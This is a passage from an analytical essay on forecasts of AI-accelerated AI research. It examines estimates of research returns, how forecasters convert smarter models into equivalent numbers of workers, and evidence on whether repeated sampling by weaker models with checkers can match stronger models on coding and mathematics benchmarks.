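| Language models at OpenAI | Just under 1 | Ho and Whitfill |

The computer vision figure is probably the most relevant of those that Eth and Davidson report, and it ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th. It measures how much less compute people needed to train image recognition systems as the number of researchers grew. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that their toy model should use the efficiency of *running* a system instead, since the number of copies depends on how much compute each one takes to run. Ho and Whitfill make the same point about the equation L = C·A, which holds exactly if *A* is the efficiency of running AI. If *A* is training efficiency, the equation holds only if the effective number of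 AI researchers rises in proportion to training compute.

Eth and Davidson raise the historical estimates of r by up to a factor of two to account for improvements beyond better training algorithms, including better scaffolding and faster text generation. They allow perhaps another doubling for capability gains that efficiency measures miss, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress took place while computing power was growing quickly. Researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, which they could not do with a fixed stock of chips.

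An estimate for a labour explosion should exclude the adjustment for capability. Eth and Davidson give no separate figure without it, but if it accounts for a factor of two, removing it would lower the top of their final range from 2 to about 1. Efficiency gains alone would then be unlikely to sustain acceleration on fixed hardware. Because the adjustment is a guess, this is only weak evidence against a labour explosion, but it means their range isn't evidence that more AIs would be enough.

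Even a reliable value of r would leave the pace of acceleration uncertain, because it is often impossible to estimate λ and β separately. In the US data, research input and productivity both rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. The data would look almost the same whether extra researchers contributed a lot while ideas quickly got harder to find, or both effects were weak. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for separating λ and β, the correlation reduces 67 years of data to the equivalent of about three independent observations. They can't even rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the measured increase in researchers had no effect on productivity. Few people would expect that, and there may be good reasons from outside the data to reject it. But the whole case for a labour explosion depends on λ, since it determines how much progress extra copies bring.

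### What the estimates count

Ho and Whitfill made two estimates of r for language models, and they fell on different sides of the threshold of 1. The first used the number of papers on language processing as a proxy for research input. Its central value was above 1, higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, and its 90% credible interval was also above 1. The second used OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers after late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending, so total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, slightly less than the input, which puts r just under 1.

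They distrust both measures of input. Counting papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields. Language models commonly use residual connections, for example, which let information skip layers of a network, and that idea owes much to computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's resources leaves out the academic research that the company draws on. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of input and raise r. However, academic ideas may matter less because nobody knows whether they will work at the scale of the largest models. If so, OpenAI's own resources would be a better measure than they first appear.

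The data on output are no better. For language models, the only figure available is an average rate of improvement, so Ho and Whitfill have to assume that progress was constant. They suspect that it may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Erdil and colleagues add that no single number measures software efficiency well, because an innovation can save far more compute in large applications than in small ones. Some fitted models also have λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, but hope the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either exponent alone.

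This evidence is compatible with an r somewhat above or somewhat below 1. The estimates also mostly cover periods when compute for experiments was growing. If that compute stopped growing, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction would divide all their estimates by three, which would put them all below 1.

But hardware would probably not stay fixed. If *C* grew steadily, progress would not keep slowing down indefinitely, even with r below 1. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, efficiency would eventually grow four times as fast as compute. AI could also help to design chips or earn the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general condition for an economy with several research sectors, each of which can make the others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if these technological effects and the extra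 research funded by higher output together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. On this analysis, software could have an r below 1 and still be part of an explosion.

### If AI can do every research task

The formula L = C·A counts every unit of AI labour as research labour, so it applies only if AI can already do every task that research requires, with no human help. Eth and Davidson start their analysis at that point, and their toy model gives each AI researcher the full range of skills. Davidson and Houlden make research labour proportional to the level of software because they assume AI has by then automated AI research. The models describe what greater throughput could do after AI reaches that point, but they don't cover whether greater throughput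 could get it there.

Growth in AI labour alone could still do a great deal, because AI that could perform every task might at first be very expensive to run. Eth and Davidson consider a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Making the system a thousand times cheaper to run would transform the laboratory's research, even if the AI gained no new abilities.

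If AI lacks even one necessary skill, *L* no longer equals C·A, as in the laboratory where finished code had to wait for humans to choose the experiments. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. GPT-2 could produce text but not do research, so running more copies, or running them more efficiently, would add nothing to *L*.

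## How do forecasts turn a smarter model into a number of workers?

Forecasters estimate how many copies of the old model would be as useful as one copy of the new one, and count each new copy as that many workers. Suppose 1,000 copies of a better model get as much research done as 3,000 copies of its predecessor. A forecaster can multiply the 1,000 copies by three to get a single figure for research labour. This converts capability into headcount, so the forecaster can use the equations for a labour explosion even though the models are also getting smarter.

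Such a rate is easiest to defend when the new model is somewhat better at work the old one could already do. If the new model can do something that no number of old copies could, a forecaster who uses a multiplier anyway is assuming something about how research works.

### A threshold for each task

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, kept capability and headcount partly separate. He assumed that AI capabilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. Each task has a training requirement, which an AI must meet before it can do the task, and a running requirement, which determines how much of the task a given stock of chips can do. A developer can make up for some missing training by using more compute when the AI runs, for instance by letting it try many answers. This trade is also an exchange rate,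 but it has limits and applies to one task at a time.

Epoch AI coded the model, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers try their own values. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Because the model has a threshold for each task, a lack of capability can delay automation even if copies are very cheap. Davidson's later work with Houlden has no such thresholds, because it starts when AI can already do all of AI research.

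### Twenty-five times as many AI researchers a year

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) combines several growth rates to estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | How it enters the total |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | 4.5 times | Part of effective training compute |
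| Better training algorithms | 3 times | Part of effective training compute |
| Effective training compute | Over 10 times | As a tenfold gain in inference efficiency |
| Inference compute | 2.5 times | As 2.5 times as many copies |
| AI research labour | 25 times | The product of the last two |

The tenfold factor is a gain in capability counted as extra workers. A company that trains with ten times as much effective compute normally gets a smarter model. For their baseline, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that it instead gets a model that is no smarter than the last one but needs a tenth of the compute to run. Only the factor of 2.5 comes directly from having more chips to run copies on.

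Their main evidence for the tenfold conversion is the price of using AI. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Less than three years later, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04. The price fell 500-fold, or roughly tenfold a year. But part of a fall in price can come from cheaper chips or thinner profit margins rather than greater efficiency.

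The theoretical support is mixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a board-game experiment by Jones (2021) in which ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times as much compute at run time. They also cite Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who studied how best to divide training compute between a larger model and more data. The second study's results imply that halving the compute needed to run a language model takes about four times as much effective training compute. By that rule, a tenfold gain in training would cut the compute needed to run a model only to about a third, and the number of AI researchers would grow eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

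The comparison with humans also depends on how one measures growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of human research effort at no more than 4% a year. If AI labour grew 25-fold in a year, it would grow by 2,400%, which is 600 times the human rate. The ratio is roughly 80 if one compares doubling times, since AI labour would double about every two and a half months and human research effort about every 18 years. The yearly percentages give a larger ratio because AI labour would compound several times within the year. By either measure, once AI did as much research as humans, it would soon account for nearly all growth in research labour.

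MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25-fold is probably too low, because companies could use the gains from training to run fewer but smarter models, and presumably would wherever that was more useful. In practice, people tend to use models close to the frontier. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although human brains and years of education differ only modestly. The 25-fold estimate also leaves out *post-training enhancements*, such as better prompting and scaffolding. Anthropic informally estimates that these add another threefold efficiency gain each year, which would raise 25-fold to 75-fold.

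The baseline makes sense as a lower bound if the conversion to cheaper copies is right and AI has reached parity with human researchers, which is the point at which MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it. Before that point, the same arithmetic gives strange results. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4 took 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2. If a developer had converted that gain one for one into cheaper copies, it would have had at least 100,000 times as many copies of GPT-2, but none of them could have done research.

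The same problem affects long projections. In their scenario without a software feedback loop, AI research labour grows about a hundred billionfold in a decade. Extra inference chips account for a factor of 10,000, and growth in effective training compute accounts for the remaining factor of ten million. A company is very unlikely to use a ten-millionfold gain in training only to run more copies of a ten-year-old model, so the hundred billion is better read as an index of progress than as a forecast of the number of AI researchers.

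### Two doublings for one

Davidson and Houlden explicitly include the value of smarter models. They measure the level of software using parallel copies as the unit. If a gain in capability speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software. They do the same for gains in thinking speed.

They then estimate that a laboratory gets two doublings of software when its training efficiency doubles, so training twice as efficiently is worth as much as having four times as many copies. Half a doubling comes from the new model needing less compute to run for its level of ability, which allows about 1.4 times as many actual copies. The other one and a half doublings come from greater capability, which counts as another factor of 2.8.

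The figure of two is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to the experiments. They estimate that training efficiency, including post-training enhancements, doubles every six months, so software in their units doubles every three months and grows 16-fold a year. They attribute a factor of two of that growth to more copies and a factor of eight to smarter ones.

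In Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model, having 30 AI copies per human researcher makes software progress 2.8 times faster, while running each copy at 30 times human speed makes it 5.5 times faster, because the parallelisation penalty applies only to the number of copies. To get the same gain from numbers alone, a laboratory would need about 290 times as many researchers. The extra copies and extra speed together make progress 15 times faster. After comparing this result with surveys and other estimates, Davidson and Houlden choose a more cautious central value of eight for the initial speed-up.

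The exchange rate between a smarter model and more workers matters most in estimating the returns to research, *r*. The estimate starts at 1.4, a figure from computer vision, and is then adjusted several times. An appendix repeats the estimate counting only gains in the efficiency of running AI.

| Adjustment | *r* with capability gains | *r* with efficiency gains only |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 | 1.4 |
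| Convert training efficiency into software | 2.8 | About 1 |
| Add gains from outside the main training run | 4 | 1 to 2 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 | Not applied |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 | Not applied |
| Easy gains used up before full automation | 1.2 | Not applied |

In the efficiency-only column, the first adjustment lowers *r* because a gain in training efficiency can produce a smaller gain in running efficiency. The second raises it because running efficiency can also improve in other ways, such as training a small model to imitate a large one or storing a model's parameters less precisely. Davidson and Houlden conclude that *r* is still fairly likely to be above 1 without any gain in capability.

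That conclusion looks too optimistic, because the appendix leaves out the three reductions that bring the main estimate down from 4 to 1.2. Applying them in the same proportions would lower the efficiency-only range from 1–2 to about 0.3–0.6. The reductions may not all apply in full. The hardware adjustment, for example, comes from comparing two estimates of progress in *training* image classifiers. But even without the last reduction, the range would be about 0.4–0.8. So with a fixed stock of hardware, these figures suggest that progress accelerates mainly because the AIs doing the research get smarter.

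Davidson and Houlden's best-known results use the *r* that includes capability. They ran many simulations with *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, an initial speed-up between twofold and 32-fold, and different limits on how far software can improve. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means the amount that better software and more compute have together produced in a year recently. They attribute half of that to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software gains.

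They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn against trusting the exact numbers. Someone who thinks AI will become cheaper but no smarter can't use the 60% figure. With a lower *r*, the initial speed-up could still compress several years of progress into one, but progress would be more likely to slow afterwards.

### From years of progress back to researchers

The simulations' results are in years of progress, which give little idea of what the AI researchers would be like. To describe them, Davidson and Houlden use an estimate that Ryan Greenblatt published in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). It applies to software progress after AI has fully automated AI research. Greenblatt guesses that for each tenfold rise in effective compute, a developer could have three times as many copies, with each copy thinking 1.25 times as fast and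 improving its rank among human professionals 20-fold.

Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer in the world to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. For an AI that is already better than everyone, Greenblatt imagines a tenfold improvement as going from the best engineer on one Earth to the best across ten Earths.

Over a millionfold rise, or six tenfold rises, these rates compound to about 1,000 times as many copies, four times the speed and a nearly 100-millionfold improvement in rank. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median technical employee of a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, so going from median to best is a thousandfold improvement. A 100-millionfold improvement is 2.7 steps of that size, so they estimate that the AI researchers would end up about three such gaps ahead of the top human expert.

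Greenblatt thinks ranking AIs against people underestimates progress beyond the human range, so he prefers to count in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people in a profession differ in ability. He estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold rise in effective compute. In his example, a company starts with 20,000 copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed and nearly as good as the best human researchers. After a millionfold rise in effective compute, it has 20 million copies at 200 times human speed. Together they do as much work as four billion people at normal speed, and each is about six standard deviations above the best humans.

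Greenblatt bases his estimate partly on how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did on exams where the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, and it scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT and up to 1.9 on AP calculus. Successive OpenAI reasoning models improved by about one standard deviation each in competitive programming and competition mathematics. Comparisons with human brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest larger gains, from two to six standard deviations per tenfold rise, but Greenblatt gives them less weight. Exams and competitions set the problem in advance, so they are poor evidence of how much better a model has become at deciding what to research.

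Greenblatt's estimate separates numbers, speed and quality, which Davidson and Houlden's measure of software combines, so it can be used to work out how much weight their simulation gives to quality. Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of effective training compute as two doublings of the number of copies, which makes a tenfold rise equivalent to 100 times as many copies. Greenblatt estimates that the same rise gives 3.75 times the throughput. Together, these figures imply that the simulation treats the improvement in quality as equivalent to about 27 times as many researchers.

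The gap widens as progress continues. If effective compute rose a millionfold, the number of copies would rise a trillionfold in Davidson and Houlden's units, while actual throughput would rise 4,000-fold under Greenblatt's split. The simulation's copies mostly represent researchers who are better than the ones it started with.

### Pricing a researcher better than any human

These exchange rates come from data on humans and existing AI models, and no one has data on researchers much better than any human. Such researchers might make some advances that no number of human researchers could make in the same time. They might also find easy ideas that every earlier researcher had missed, in which case the historical record of ideas getting harder to find would be a poor guide to their progress.

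Davidson accepts much of this objection. He expects a large fraction of the progress, and probably most of it, to come from better researchers rather than more or faster ones. But he replies that one can still estimate the value of a small improvement and apply that estimate repeatedly. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation better than average is worth three average researchers, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times faster. If every further standard deviation also makes progress 1.5 times faster, a researcher nearly six standard deviations above average makes it ten times faster. In the model, this researcher counts as about 500 average researchers.

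Davidson agrees that perhaps no number of average researchers could match the genius. The model has a second unrealistic assumption, that extra copies remain just as useful however many there already are. He hopes the two errors roughly cancel. Literal copies would run out of useful things to do, but most of the copies in the model stand for greater ability, which he assumes keeps helping.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a crowd can't replace a genius, since the forecast needs only the right speed of progress, not a real crowd. But the forecast still requires each step in ability above the human range to be worth as much as the steps within it. Davidson suspects that steps might be worth more near the top of the human range, because the best researcher in the world has no competition for the ideas that only they can find. Greenblatt sees large differences between the best and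 the median AI researchers, which suggests that returns to ability don't fall off quickly within the human range, but he thinks they could still fall sharply just beyond it.

Even within the human range, the conversion from capability to number of workers is uncertain enough to change the forecast. Davidson says his central assumptions imply that a tenfold rise in effective training compute makes research four times faster. A second estimate of his, which combined Greenblatt's figures with a survey of researchers at AI companies, came to only 2.2 times. The survey asked how much faster progress would be if top experts replaced median researchers. Davidson thought the difference suggested that he might have given capability too much weight, although the second figure could be too low because Greenblatt assumes that some of the compute goes to extra copies and speed.

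If 2.2 is right and the other adjustments stay the same, the central value of *r* falls from 1.2 to between about 0.7 and 1, depending on whether 2.2 already includes the benefit of cheaper copies. Progress would then no longer be expected to accelerate on fixed hardware.

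## Can many weaker researchers replace a stronger one?

In the standard growth model, enough weaker researchers can always replace a stronger one. Tadepalli objects with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Because the model counts all research labour in a single unit, it implies that if a first-year computer science student supplies even a little of that labour, some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Radford. A parallelisation penalty (λ below 1) doesn't change this conclusion.

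Tadepalli calls the conclusion implausible, and that seems right. Still, a crowd of students could probably beat Radford at some parts of his job, such as finding bugs in a large program. Whether many weaker researchers can replace a stronger one depends on how likely each of them is to succeed at the task and whether anyone can recognise the success.

### How many attempts it takes

Suppose an ordinary researcher has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem. A laboratory that makes a thousand independent attempts then has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000), and one that makes 5,000 has a 99% chance. To benefit from the extra attempts, the laboratory needs a test that can pick out a correct answer from the many failures. If it has to choose at random, its chance of getting a correct answer is still one in a thousand.

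Most research takes several steps. Suppose a project has three necessary steps, and an ordinary researcher has a 1% chance of getting each one right. If the laboratory can check only the final result, it needs about a million attempts on average, because all three steps go right in only one attempt in a million. If it can check each step, it needs about 100 attempts at each, or 300 in total. With ten such steps, the two figures are 10^20 and 1,000.

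A better researcher with a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the three steps needs eight attempts on average if only the final result can be checked, and six if every step can be. The better researcher is therefore worth 125,000 ordinary researchers in the first case and 50 in the second, even though everyone's abilities are the same in both. This is a problem for any forecast that converts capability into headcount at a single rate.

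Checks on single steps are often missing. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* that a test of finished work may not help in choosing between unfinished versions. For example, a program's tests may give very little indication of whether a half-written change is heading in the right direction.

More attempts don't help if the chance of success is zero, but a language model's chance is rarely exactly zero. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Monkeys* that a model which gives every possible text some probability would eventually write any answer, much as monkeys at typewriters would eventually write a play. In practice, though, a chance of one in 10^20 is too small for repeated attempts to help.

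### Repeated attempts with and without a checker

Brown and colleagues tested how much a weak model improves when it gets many attempts at each task. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, and checked the results with the projects' own tests. The model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Repeated attempts with a weak model could also be cheaper than a single attempt with a stronger one. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

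The gains were very uneven, though. On a set of competitive programming problems, 10,000 attempts raised the share solved by the small model Gemma-2B from 0.02% to 7.1%. Eight models from the Pythia family, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues also compared two Llama 3 models using equal inference compute. The smaller model, which made more attempts, solved more mathematics problems, but the larger one almost always solved more competitive programming problems.

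All these results depend on having a way to recognise a correct answer. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues used the answer key to count how often at least one attempt was right. For the smaller Llama 3 model, the share rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried to choose an answer without the key, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. The largest improvement from the same hundredfold increase in attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

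Even the 98.4% may be too high. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic marking with marking by people and reports that the automatic score stays too high however many attempts a model makes. The problem is worse on harder questions. A correct final number can come from a bad argument, which matters little in an exam but a great deal if other researchers want to build on the argument.

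The same pattern holds for newer models, with smaller gaps. Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems. A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks. At least one of the eight was correct on 79.0%, and an AI selector that criticised and compared the candidates reached 76.4%, over three quarters of the available gain. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters can match one with 70 billion on mathematics if it has a perfect checker, but that checking can take more compute than producing the answers.

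### Attempts that fail together

The 63% in the first example depends on the attempts being independent, but copies of a model have the same weaknesses. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates how much this matters for the smaller Llama 3 model, which solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helps less than one might hope, because Llama 3 and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same problems (their success rates have a correlation of 0.80).

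Checkers make mistakes too, and Iyengar gives a formula for the damage. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is correct and the checker accepts it, and let *s* be the chance that the checker accepts an attempt at all. If the laboratory picks at random among the accepted answers, its chance of picking a correct one after *N* attempts at a problem is

success = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N)

As *N* grows, the second part approaches 1 and success levels off at a/s, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

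If the researcher has a one in a thousand chance of success and the checker accepts every correct answer along with 1% of wrong ones, the checker will accept, on average, one correct answer and ten wrong ones in every 1,000 attempts. The laboratory will then pick correctly about 9% of the time. Adding more of these researchers would not raise that figure, even if they made a million attempts. With a better researcher who has a 10% chance per attempt, the same checker accepts about 100 correct answers and nine wrong ones in every 1,000, so the laboratory can pick correctly about 92% of the time.

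Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, reached this conclusion using two sets of short programming tasks whose tests miss some errors. They found that weaker models could not match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong model, however many attempts they made. When wrong answers were treated as harmful, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because further attempts mostly gave the tests more chances to pass a wrong answer.

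My example is slightly unfair to the weaker researcher because the checker is equally likely to accept either researcher's mistakes. Iyengar finds that tests on programming problems let through a larger share of stronger models' mistakes, presumably because those mistakes are more plausible. If the checker accepted 5% of the better researcher's wrong answers instead of 1%, the better researcher's ceiling would fall from 92% to 69%, which is still far above the weaker researcher's 9%.

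Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that many weak judges can make up for the lack of a good one under the right conditions. If a judge who sees one correct and one incorrect solution prefers the correct one 55% of the time, the majority verdict of 1,000 independent comparisons will be right more than 99% of the time. But AI judges are no more independent than AI researchers. Iyengar finds that a third of the wrong answers on a set of 500 MATH problems fool at least six of eight AI judges, and in those cases more votes only confirm the mistake. Giving the judge new information seems more promising. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues showed a judge more of the surrounding software but kept the candidate solutions the same, it recovered 40% of the available gain instead of 24%.

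### Trading training for inference

A laboratory can use extra inference compute to run more attempts, or to let the model think for longer or search more widely in each attempt. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how much training compute these methods could replace at the same level of performance.

| Type of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute per task |
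|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no special facts or skills | About 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | About 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

They had seen the largest savings only in programming and formal mathematics, and did not expect many economically important tasks to resemble these. When solutions were hard to check, repeated attempts could replace at most a tenfold increase in training compute, and this required about 28 times as much inference compute.

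The estimates predate reasoning models, but Ruiloba Portilla (2026) finds a similar rate for recent ones in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis he did as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but his token counts give about 14-fold.

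He also finds that performance eventually stops rising with more inference, and that models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget. Some of that advantage may come from other differences, since he compares models from different developers and years. A cleaner comparison is between two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token. On a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller one gained more. In general, the larger model made better use of extra inference on the harder benchmarks, which is evidence against relying on many copies of a small model for difficult research.

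These exchange rates matter for forecasts that convert capability into numbers of workers. Davidson and Houlden treat a tenfold rise in effective training compute as equivalent to 100 times as many copies, which is at the top of the range for most tasks in the table, but not absurd. However, the trade has been observed for only one or two tenfold steps on most tasks, and perhaps four on the most favourable ones. A millionfold rise is six steps, so the experiments can't confirm the exchange rate that far out, even if the copies are only a unit of account.

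### Open problems with a reliable checker

Most of these experiments use problems that people have already solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test closer to research, made up of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. To solve one, an AI has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. This rules out poor checking as the reason for a failure, but an AI may sometimes fail because of the extra work of writing a proof in Lean. One earlier AI result took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

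Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, Astra had nearly twice the intended budget because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the testers used those of an older model. To correct for this, they did not count a third solution, which had cost $405.

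This result shows that Astra is better at these problems, but weaker models might still solve them with enough attempts. The other four models made only eight attempts between them on the two conjectures that Astra solved, which is too few to tell how many they would need. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, all eight would still fail about 6% of the time, yet a model with that chance would be very likely to succeed within ten attempts.

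Epoch AI did make more attempts with Astra itself, with larger budgets and various set-ups, at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Repeated attempts and larger budgets raised the number of solved conjectures only from two to five. If Astra had a 10% chance on every conjecture, three attempts at each would have solved about 18 of them, most only once. Instead, it solved two every time, three some of the time and the rest never. Llama 3's results on much easier problems showed the same pattern. A few more attempts are useful mainly for the small group of problems that a model can solve only some of the time.

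Some of the unsolved conjectures were soon solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of results, shows 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The list doesn't report how many attempts or how much compute those proofs took, so they could have come from a better model, a much bigger search or both.

Results on Epoch AI's older FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, are mixed on whether many runs of a weaker model can match a stronger one. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems it had failed in every previous run, and it solved none. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that all earlier models together had solved 13 of the 48 hardest problems, while GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run, including four that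 no earlier model had solved. But in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten runs of the standard GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the hardest problems, the same share as one run of the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro.

Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark, since Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and a correct solution won't match a wrong answer key. The two versions of GPT-5.4 matched on a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of the ten runs got it right, but someone without the answer key would still have to work out which run that was.

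### Human researchers and the choice of problem

Human mathematics is the obvious place to look for problems that a stronger mind solved after many weaker ones had failed. Conjecture 1 on Epoch AI's list, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of numbers such as 1, 2, 4, 8, in which no two selections add up to the same total. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians improved the known limits over the decades without settling the question, and Astra found a counterexample in 27 hours.

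That is less decisive than it sounds, because ordinary mathematicians might have found some of these answers if they had happened to try the right thing. More mathematicians would have helped with those problems. Bloom's website lists over 600 open problems, and nobody knows how many hours of serious effort have gone into any one of them. Adamczewski and Bloom describe Astra's argument about conjecture 74 as elementary, and they warn that even famous problems can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

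Some scientists produce hundreds of times as much as their peers, but this evidence is similarly ambiguous. These scientists may be doing work that no colleague could do, or they may be making discoveries that several colleagues would have made a year or two later. In the second case, losing one of them would delay the field much less than the difference in output suggests.

Choosing a problem is a separate skill from solving it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. In all these experiments, as in exams, the solvers worked on a question someone else had chosen.

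After OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra in August 2026, it became clearer how much the choice matters. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that the publicly available Claude Fable reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* relays a report that both Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol had proved one of the results in their ordinary chat interfaces.

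Alpöge works for a competitor, and this was not a like-for-like test, but the claim still suggests that weaker models can do more than their results on unselected problems imply. However, someone who tries only the ten problems that Astra has solved already knows that an AI can solve them. On Epoch AI's list, Astra solved about one conjecture in 34 at the standard budget. A weaker model that works only on the solved conjectures skips the other 33, but in real research somebody has to pay for the compute spent on those too.

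### From many attempts to a better model

A laboratory can also use its successful attempts to train the next model. Stroebl and colleagues mention that developers already do this with reasoning models. The old model makes many attempts, a checker keeps the ones that pass, and the developer trains the new model on those. If the training works, the new model may solve in one attempt what used to take hundreds. Throughput has then produced a more capable model, and the next round of attempts can start from harder problems.

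This is probably the best reply to the view that weaker researchers can only do more of the same. But it has the same weaknesses as repeated sampling. A model that never solves a problem produces no examples to learn from, and wrong answers that the checker accepts end up in the training data.

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that developers are running such a loop. He found that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI tests has been falling about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by another of his calculations. This makes training examples much cheaper to generate. Developers have also been moving towards smaller models that are cheap to run. He accepts that this evidence is circumstantial. Cheap inference also helps developers serve customers, and public data can't show what a laboratory does with its own models.

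### Which research tasks suit a crowd

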